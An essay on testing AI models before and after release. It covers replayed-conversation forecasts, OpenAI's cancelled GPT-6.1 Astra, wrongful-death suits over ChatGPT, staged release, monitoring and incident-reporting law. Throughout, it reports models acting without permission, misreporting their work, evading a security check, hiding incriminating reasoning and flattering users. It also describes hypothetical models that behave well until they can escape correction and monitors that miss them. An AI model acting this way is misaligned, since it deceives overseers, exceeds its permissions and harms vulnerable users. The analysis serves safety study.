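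OpenAI has kept using the method. The GPT-6 Astra system card reports a simulation on more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks, in which the model drew about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The card also reports that GPT-6 Astra is less likely than its predecessor to write anything incriminating in its reasoning. In the GPT-5 study, graders read the model's reasoning to detect dishonesty. If graders also did so here, some of the fall in flags could reflect better concealment instead of better behaviour.

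### A version for outsiders

Only the developer has its users' private conversations. Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, to see what an outside auditor could do. WildChat's creators had offered people free use of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for permission to publish the transcripts.

The team replayed 100,000 WildChat conversations to each of three models. The resulting forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private data. The WildChat forecasts were right about which of two models would have more of a given fault 63.9% of the time, only modestly better than chance. Outsiders also usually can't see a model's reasoning. Hiding it from the graders raised the average error on dishonesty and similar faults from 2.5-fold to 3.1-fold, though this difference could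 be due to chance.

An auditor could use WildChat's conversations to find out roughly which faults are common and which are rare, but they would be a poor way to tell two similar models apart. The conversations come from people using ChatGPT, so they may be less informative about other companies' models. They also date from before people gave chatbots the long tasks that agents do now. An outsider would need access to the model before release to prevent the first harm. Without that access, they could still use WildChat to shorten the detection delay.

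### What replayed conversations miss

A fault that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. At 100 million conversations a day, it would occur about ten times on the first day after release. The rule of three applies to a simulation that finds no faults, as it does to any other test. OpenAI does not expect its method to measure anything rarer than one in 200,000 messages.

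Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily and correcting for the oversampling afterwards. Suppose 1% of conversations are about medicines and all failures of a certain kind occur in them. A sample drawn only from those conversations would contain the failure 100 times as often as a random sample, and the developer could divide by 100 to get the overall rate. This works only for dangers that somebody has foreseen well enough to know which conversations to sample.

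A new feature has no past conversations, so no sample of ordinary chats could have contained the days-long jobs that OpenAI's staff later gave to the long-running model. People also change what they ask for when a model gets better or when something happens in the news. In the GPT-5 series, the typical fault's rate varied more from week to week under one model than from one model to the next. Changes OpenAI made to ChatGPT in the meantime may have caused some of that variation. The researchers now think they should have sampled only the most recent conversations.

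The simulation also produces only a single reply. A slightly flattering model may make its user bolder with every message, until the user asks for approval of something reckless. In a replay, the user has been talking to the older model, so they may never send that request. This seems to have mattered little in the GPT-5 series. Replaying GPT-5.4's own conversations, which included any effect it had already had on its users, changed the forecasts by at most a factor of 2.5. Early attempts to simulate several turns did not improve the forecasts much. But these models were fairly similar to their predecessors, and a model with a very different manner could have a larger effect on its users.

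### Would it have caught the sycophancy of April 2025?

Nobody has published a replay with HH, the GPT-4o version that OpenAI withdrew, but one can infer that replay would very probably have caught its sycophancy if a grader had checked for it. Flattery was common enough in ordinary use that people recognised it within about three days, so a sample of 100,000 replies should have contained many examples.

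Without a grader for sycophancy, it is doubtful that this method would have caught HH's flattery. The 20 categories in the GPT-5.4 study don't include sycophancy. The nearest are emotional reliance and the reinforcement of delusional beliefs, which might have covered the reply to the user who had stopped taking medication, but not the praise for a silly business idea. The audit in step 3 could have detected the change in tone, but it looks for new behavior, and the previous version was sycophantic too, so HH's flattery might not have stood out.

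OpenAI could have obtained the same evidence by grading replies from the A/B test, as it later did with GPT-5. But deployment simulation could have supplied it before any user saw the model.

### The release that OpenAI cancelled

In September 2026, OpenAI's tests stopped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model the company had planned to put into ChatGPT and Codex. On 28 September, after the Wall Street Journal broke the news, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

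Kanchwala reports in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* that the model had done worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, which tested for acting without permission and misreporting its own actions. Pearl adds that the model sometimes turned to outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe.

GPT-6.1 Astra was also less lazy, which was an improvement. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between staying within the scope of a task and carrying on when the task gets difficult. A model must get past some obstacles to be useful, but if it never stops, it will eventually do something its user did not want. OpenAI had turned similar incidents with the long-running model into new tests, which may be why it caught the behaviour before release this time. It isn't known whether deployment simulation played any part.

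Outside experts welcomed the decision but wanted more information. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford called for independent oversight, so that such choices do not depend on a company's voluntary process. Barez also warned that training a model to do better on the tests that exposed a problem does not necessarily fix it. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, compared the model to a car whose brakes sometimes fail, but noted that the published information did not show how likely the model was to cause harm.

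OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra instead, about seven weeks later. According to the summary of OpenAI's findings in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations, but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work and showed more signs of evaluation awareness. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a separate section on "blocker deception". Poor reporting was one of the two reasons for cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra. Without comparable scores for that model and GPT-6.2 Astra, outsiders can't judge how much of the problem OpenAI fixed and how much it decided to accept.

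Even so, we need cases like this to judge evaluation fairly, because escaped errors include only the faults that testing missed. Suppose one company's models have 20 serious faults in a year and its tests catch 18, while another company's models have two and its tests catch neither. Each company has two escaped errors, but the first company's tests caught 90% of the faults and the second's caught none. An outsider would need to know about the 18 faults that never reached users to calculate those percentages, and a company would normally fix most of those without telling anyone.

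Nobody can confirm that OpenAI was right to stop GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model was never used by hundreds of millions of people. Deployment simulation has the same difficulty, since step 5 requires a release. If a company holds back the models with the worst forecasts, it can check its forecasts only on models that looked acceptable, and it won't find out how many of its alarms were false. Monitored use by a small number of staff could provide some of the missing evidence, but it would expose the company to the faults it is worried about.

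## When detection after release comes too late

A company that finds a fault after release can usually restore the old version and write a new test. Neither helps much if the damage is permanent or the fault has spread somewhere the company can't reach. A discovery can come too late for several unrelated reasons, and a remedy for one often doesn't help with another.

### How many failures happen before a fix

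The simplest reason is scale:

harm before a fix = uses per day × failure rate × days to fix

A system that is used 10 million times a day and fails once in every 10,000 uses will fail 1,000 times a day. If developers fix the fault four days after release, it will already have caused 4,000 failures, and if they take 40 days, it will have caused 40,000.

The days to fix include the wait for a first report. In the discovery model, the average wait is one divided by the number of reports per day, which is uses per day × failure rate × reporting probability. Multiplying the wait by the number of failures per day cancels out both the amount of use and the failure rate:

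failures before the first report = 1 ÷ reporting probability

If users report one failure in 1,000, the company hears of the fault after about 1,000 failures, however many customers it has. Having more customers only makes the report arrive sooner. After the report, however, more customers means more failures while engineers work on the fault. In the example, the first report arrives after one day on average. If engineers then need 39 days to find and repair the fault, the system fails another 39,000 times.

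When a popular product has an obvious fault, most of the damage comes from slow diagnosis, but if hardly anyone recognises the fault, most of the damage can happen before the company hears of it. If only one failure in 100,000 is reported, the same product will fail an average of 100,000 times before the first report.

### Deaths linked to ChatGPT

Rolling back a model can't help someone who has already acted on its answer. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of its weekly users, or around 1.2 million people at the time, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. If a new version gave a dangerous answer to one in 1,000 of them, about 1,200 people would receive one in the first week.

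Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025 after months of telling ChatGPT about his suicidal thoughts. In August his parents sued OpenAI and Sam Altman for wrongful death, product liability and negligence. They allege that ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, gave their son information about suicide methods and discouraged him from confiding in his mother.

The family's *First Amended Complaint* (2025) also alleges that Altman moved GPT-4o's launch to 13 May 2024, the day before a Google event, and that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety testing into a week. Altman allegedly overruled staff who asked for more time for red teaming. OpenAI disputes these claims. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, told TIME that the company "wanted to beat Google Gemini".

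The complaint also alleges that OpenAI seems to have tested GPT-4o almost entirely with single prompts, and that the model scored 100% on refusing requests for self-harm instructions. When OpenAI later tested it in conversations of several turns, it scored 73.5%. The two tests used different conversations, so some of the gap may come from harder prompts. But OpenAI acknowledged on the day of the lawsuit that its safeguards can become less reliable in long exchanges. If length was the problem, another three months of single-prompt testing would not have revealed it.

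The family also alleges that OpenAI changed ChatGPT's rules shortly before the launch. The earlier guidelines required it to refuse requests for self-harm content, while the new ones required it not to encourage self-harm but also not to end the conversation. If this is right, part of the behaviour resulted from OpenAI's decision about what the model should do, and the model might have passed a test of whether it followed the rules.

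In its November 2025 answer to the lawsuit, OpenAI called the death a tragedy but denied that ChatGPT had caused it. It said the chatbot had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had described risk factors going back years before he used it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). *OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide* reports that the company also described GPT-4o's mental health testing before release as thorough. OpenAI invoked Section 230, a US law that protects online services from liability for much of what others post. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI complained that the family had quoted the chats selectively, and said it had given the court the transcripts under seal. Carrier Management (2025) reported that Edelson called the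 answer "disturbing" and objected to the argument that Adam had broken the terms of use.

The two sides' claims about testing can both be true. A model can pass a thorough set of tests that doesn't include long conversations.

In the Superior Court of California's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), a San Francisco judge combined the Raine case with 11 others in February 2026, over the Raines' objection, and paused all 12 until a coordinating trial judge took over. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that a judge refused in April to pause a separate federal case over two deaths, so that case is going ahead.

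The number of suits is still growing. On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of eight states sued OpenAI, mainly alleging that it falsely claimed its products were safe. Florida had sued in June, and *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) explains that nine state courts will now consider many of the same claims. The states also accuse the company of hurrying from one model to the next with too little safety testing. A new group of private suits includes one over the death of a 15-year-old, according to Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents the plaintiffs and expects these cases to join the California proceeding.

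In another suit, the parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the medicine that was keeping her alive, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. In a case over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

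We can't tell from the number of deaths among users how many ChatGPT caused. More than a million people a week express suicidal intent to it, so some would die whatever it wrote, and it may have helped others stay alive. A court can examine one person's transcripts and history, but estimating the overall effect would require comparing similar people who used different versions of the chatbot.

The lawsuits came very late as a warning about testing. The multi-turn score for GPT-4o became public in August 2025, almost 15 months after the model's release. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026) announced new tests that simulate extended conversations about mental health. By then, ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users.

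### When the next model is already in training

Developers train new models on old models' replies, so a fault in one model can pass to later ones. Whether it does depends on how long developers take to find the cause.

| Fault | Time to find the cause | Where the fault was |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's flattery | About 5 days, for a provisional explanation | Training |
| Claude Code's lost reasoning | At most 15 days | Product code |
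| Bugs on Claude's servers | 5 to 6 weeks | Server software |
| ChatGPT's goblins | About 4 months | Training |

Between August 2025 and March 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, about one model every ten weeks. The search for the source of the goblins took longer than ten weeks, and OpenAI began training GPT-5.5 before the search ended. The server bugs also took weeks to explain, but training could not pass them on to a new Claude model.

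Engineers have less time to find a fault than the full gap between releases. If a model comes out every ten weeks and its training starts six weeks before release, they have only four weeks after each release before training starts on the next model. They can still filter the data or retrain later, with more work, but only once they know what to remove. A habit not tied to particular words, such as a slight tendency to give overconfident medical advice, could stay in the training data for several generations of models.

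### Copies that nobody can take back

The results that OpenAI's long-running model published had already spread by the time OpenAI withdrew them. According to OpenAI, six later record-setting entries in the same contest cited them, including one from Claude Opus 4.7, a competitor's model that another company was testing. The results described a harmless improvement in training small language models, but withdrawing them would have worked no better if they had described a way to attack a power station.

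A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, has the same problem with the whole model. Suppose 2,000 clinics download the veterinary company's assistant. The company then finds the fault and publishes a corrected version, but 800 clinics never install it. If each of those 800 produces 50 dosage cards a day and one card in 10,000 is wrong, the old copies will keep producing four wrong cards a day. The company can't switch them off and may not know which clinics have them, so the number of days to fix in the exposure formula has no upper limit.

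Hosted models are easier to correct because every user relies on the same few servers. But people may already have saved code or advice that the model wrote, and a rollback doesn't change those copies.

### When nobody checks what happens next

A nurse at the invented clinic eventually compared two cards and found the misread weight. If the assistant had sent doses straight to a dispensing machine, no nurse would have seen the cards, and the clinic would have learned of the error only when a cat got sick. The faulty default judgments in Los Angeles got through in a similar way.

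According to the Raines' complaint, OpenAI's monitoring flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm content, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence, but the company never stopped a conversation. Flags allegedly rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April. The complaint also says that OpenAI could end conversations automatically when users asked for copyrighted text. If this account is right, a better detector for individual messages might have made no difference, because there was no rule or person to respond to the flags.

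His parents learned about the conversations by searching his devices after his death. This kind of harm is very unlikely to be reported when conversations are private. The user may be the only person who sees the replies, and may be too ill or too trusting to report them, or may have died.

### A model that waits

The tests and monitoring described so far rely on a model misbehaving at least occasionally while someone can still correct it. A model might instead behave well because it is supervised, and act differently once it can disable supervision or copy itself somewhere its supervisors can't reach.

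Statistics from ordinary use would give no warning of a failure that occurs only when a model has a chance to escape correction. A chatbot with 100 million conversations a day has 36.5 billion in a year. If none contained a failure, and graders could recognise every failure, the rule of three would put the failure rate in such conversations below about one in 12 billion. But if none of them gave the model a chance to escape correction, that bound would not apply to how the model would behave when it had one.

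None of the faults in the developers' postmortems was of this kind. The long-running model, by contrast, told its user and wrote in its reasoning that it was working around a security check. That makes the incident useful to study, but it provides little evidence about a model that had learned to hide such plans.

### Whether release is a good way to learn

OpenAI argues that careful release is the best way to find faults while they are still small. Test conditions never perfectly match real use, so some faults will appear only in use. Those faults should do little harm if few people have the system, somebody is monitoring it and the company can pause it. Each one can also become a new test. Altman made a broader version of the argument at a TED conference in April 2025, describing releasing systems and "getting feedback while the stakes are relatively low". The Raines point out in their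 complaint that he said this on the day their son died.

The case of the long-running model supports several of these premises. Existing tests missed its behaviour, and OpenAI withdrew a system that its own staff valued. The company also reports that improving results on tests it built from incidents led to safer behaviour in use, though it gives no figures. The evidence that such lessons carry over to new kinds of fault is weaker, as Wu's incidents and Anthropic's Claude Code problems suggest. The lawsuits bear on whether the stakes are low. They may be low when a few staff use a model under monitoring, and high when the same model has 900 million users, some of them in crisis.

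In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022), John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, accepts much of OpenAI's argument. Engineers in most fields try a design, see what goes wrong and try again, and Wentworth thinks that if this works for AI, humanity will probably be all right. He concludes that catastrophes are concentrated in the cases where it doesn't work, and that research should focus on those cases. They include a jump in ability so sudden that the first system of its kind has to be right the first time, and a system that deliberately hides its faults.

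Wentworth also worries about more ordinary failures. People may not see a problem, and training on their approval can reward a model for concealing it. They may also fail to ask the right question. In one of Wentworth's examples, a language model designs a cheap fusion generator that works as promised, and the plans spread before anyone asks whether the generator could easily be turned into a bomb.

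This argument shows where the danger would lie if the rest of the reasoning is right, but not how likely any of these cases is. One can also reply that trial and error usually works in part, and that experience can lead to better tools for finding faults, as it did with OpenAI's sycophancy test.

The recorded episodes support some of Wentworth's premises better than others. GPT-4o's A/B test is a good example of approval hiding a fault, and the experiments by Wen and colleagues are another, despite the problems with their training setup. There is also a little evidence on sudden jumps. Earlier models had stopped trying when they reached the barrier meant to keep their work off the public internet, but the long-running model got past it in an hour. A modest gain in persistence turned a tendency that had done no damage into a real incident, though the company still had time to respond.

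Paul Christiano describes a slower kind of failure in *What failure looks like* (2019). Trial and error works best for goals that people can measure quickly, such as persuading a voter, and badly for goals that take years to judge, such as helping the voter choose wisely. In his scenario, as AI systems become more powerful, they get better at the measurable substitutes faster than at the real goals. No single failure is alarming enough to stop the process, and people gradually lose the ability to steer it.

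This would happen only if the substitutes drifted away from what people want faster than people could improve them, and if competition discouraged anyone from slowing down. ChatGPT's history fits the first premise only in part, since OpenAI started measuring the flattery that users' approval had rewarded. The commercial pressure is better documented, for example in the company's goal of increasing daily users. Faults that nobody has named or measured would be better evidence for Christiano, but the record doesn't include them.

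Christiano's essay also describes a more abrupt scenario in which training produces systems that seek influence for its own sake and behave well to gain trust. Many of them could then fail together during a war or a large cyberattack, when people depend on them too heavily to recover. Christiano adds that if developers are good at correcting small failures, there may be no medium-sized ones to persuade everyone else of the danger.

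This scenario requires such systems to arise, to recognise when misbehaviour is safe for them, and to avoid revealing themselves before then. The recorded incidents provide little evidence about whether such systems will arise. Models can already recognise many artificial tests, although GPT-5.2 rarely identified replayed conversations as tests. The strongest objection to the scenario is that the system must never slip. At ChatGPT's scale, a model that gave itself away once in 10 million conversations would do so ten times a day. Somebody would still have to recognise the slip, and after seeing many harmless oddities they might dismiss it as another.

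Mowshowitz, on the blog thezvi, praised OpenAI for pausing the long-running model but doubted that it had fixed the underlying problem. He argues that learning from release works if developers trace an incident to its root cause, and that repeatedly patching the latest symptom is like "sitting on a time bomb". OpenAI's replay measured what the new safeguards caught, so it doesn't show that the model attempted fewer unwanted actions. One action the safeguards missed would have shut down every process the model was allowed to stop on a server. OpenAI rated it low severity, but the command failed only because it timed out.

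Mowshowitz also observes that the known escapes from restricted environments were discovered largely because the models were reporting finished work. A model that escaped for some other reason might not send such a report. This seriously weakens the case for learning from release, because a company can learn only from the incidents it detects.

### Staged release and monitoring

In a staged release, a developer gives a new version to a small share of users before everyone else. This limits exposure, but it does not reduce the average number of failures before the first report, which depends only on the probability that a failure is reported. The table uses the earlier example of 10 million uses a day and one failure in 10,000 uses, and assumes that a fix takes ten days from the first report.

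| Release | Share of failures reported | Average wait for first report | Failures before it | Failures in the next ten days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone at once | 1 in 1,000 | 1 day | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 1% of use | 1 in 1,000 | 100 days | 1,000 | 100 |
| 1% of use, closely monitored | 1 in 2 | 5 hours | 2 | 100 |

A company is unlikely to keep a new model at 1% of use for 100 days. If it waits a week and relies on ordinary complaints, it has about a 7% chance of receiving even one report before it expands the release. Close monitoring makes the small release much more useful, and an immediate pause would also prevent most of the failures in the last column. OpenAI therefore has good reason to insist that a release be both limited and monitored, at least for faults like this one.

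Monitoring a partial release works less well for rare faults. At one failure in 10 million, a 1% release would produce one failure every 100 days, so even perfect monitoring would probably detect nothing in the first week. A monitor can also only increase reporting of faults it can recognise. OpenAI's whole-session monitor would be little use against a plausible error in a medical answer unless it had the correct answer.

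### Legal duties to report incidents

California's SB 53, a law on the most powerful AI models, took effect on 1 January 2026. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

The definition is narrow. It covers injuries or deaths that result from tampering with or stealing a model's weights, or from loss of control over a model. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a danger of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. Finally, it covers a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic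 risk. A death like Adam Raine's would probably not qualify. The long-running model might not have either, since it was open about what it was doing.

The European Union's AI Act has a broader definition, which includes a death or serious harm to someone's health that an AI system causes directly or indirectly. Since 2 August 2025 the Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay, and the European Commission's power to fine them began a year later. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, sets deadlines for a first report:

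- 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure
- 5 days for a serious security breach, including theft of a model's weights
- 10 days for a death
- 15 days for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment

The Act has a similar duty for "high-risk" systems, such as some used in hiring or medical devices. That duty depends on rules that were due in August 2026. In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

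All these deadlines start when a company learns of an incident, so they can't make it learn of one sooner. The European duty also depends on a link between the model and the harm, which OpenAI denies in the Raine case. Reporting could still help other developers look for the same fault. But California's public summaries, which start in 2027, will be anonymised and published only once a year, and a company that releases a model every ten weeks would release five more between summaries.

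Staged release, monitoring and reporting can reduce the number of people a fault reaches, and they may reveal it before the next model starts training. They can't undo an injury to the first person affected or delete copies of the model that people have already downloaded. They also provide little protection against a model that waits to misbehave until it can escape correction, because it would behave well in the small release and leave nothing to flag or report. To find such a model, a developer would need to examine its internal workings or test it with a convincing fake opportunity to escape correction, and a model that recognises tests may not take it.
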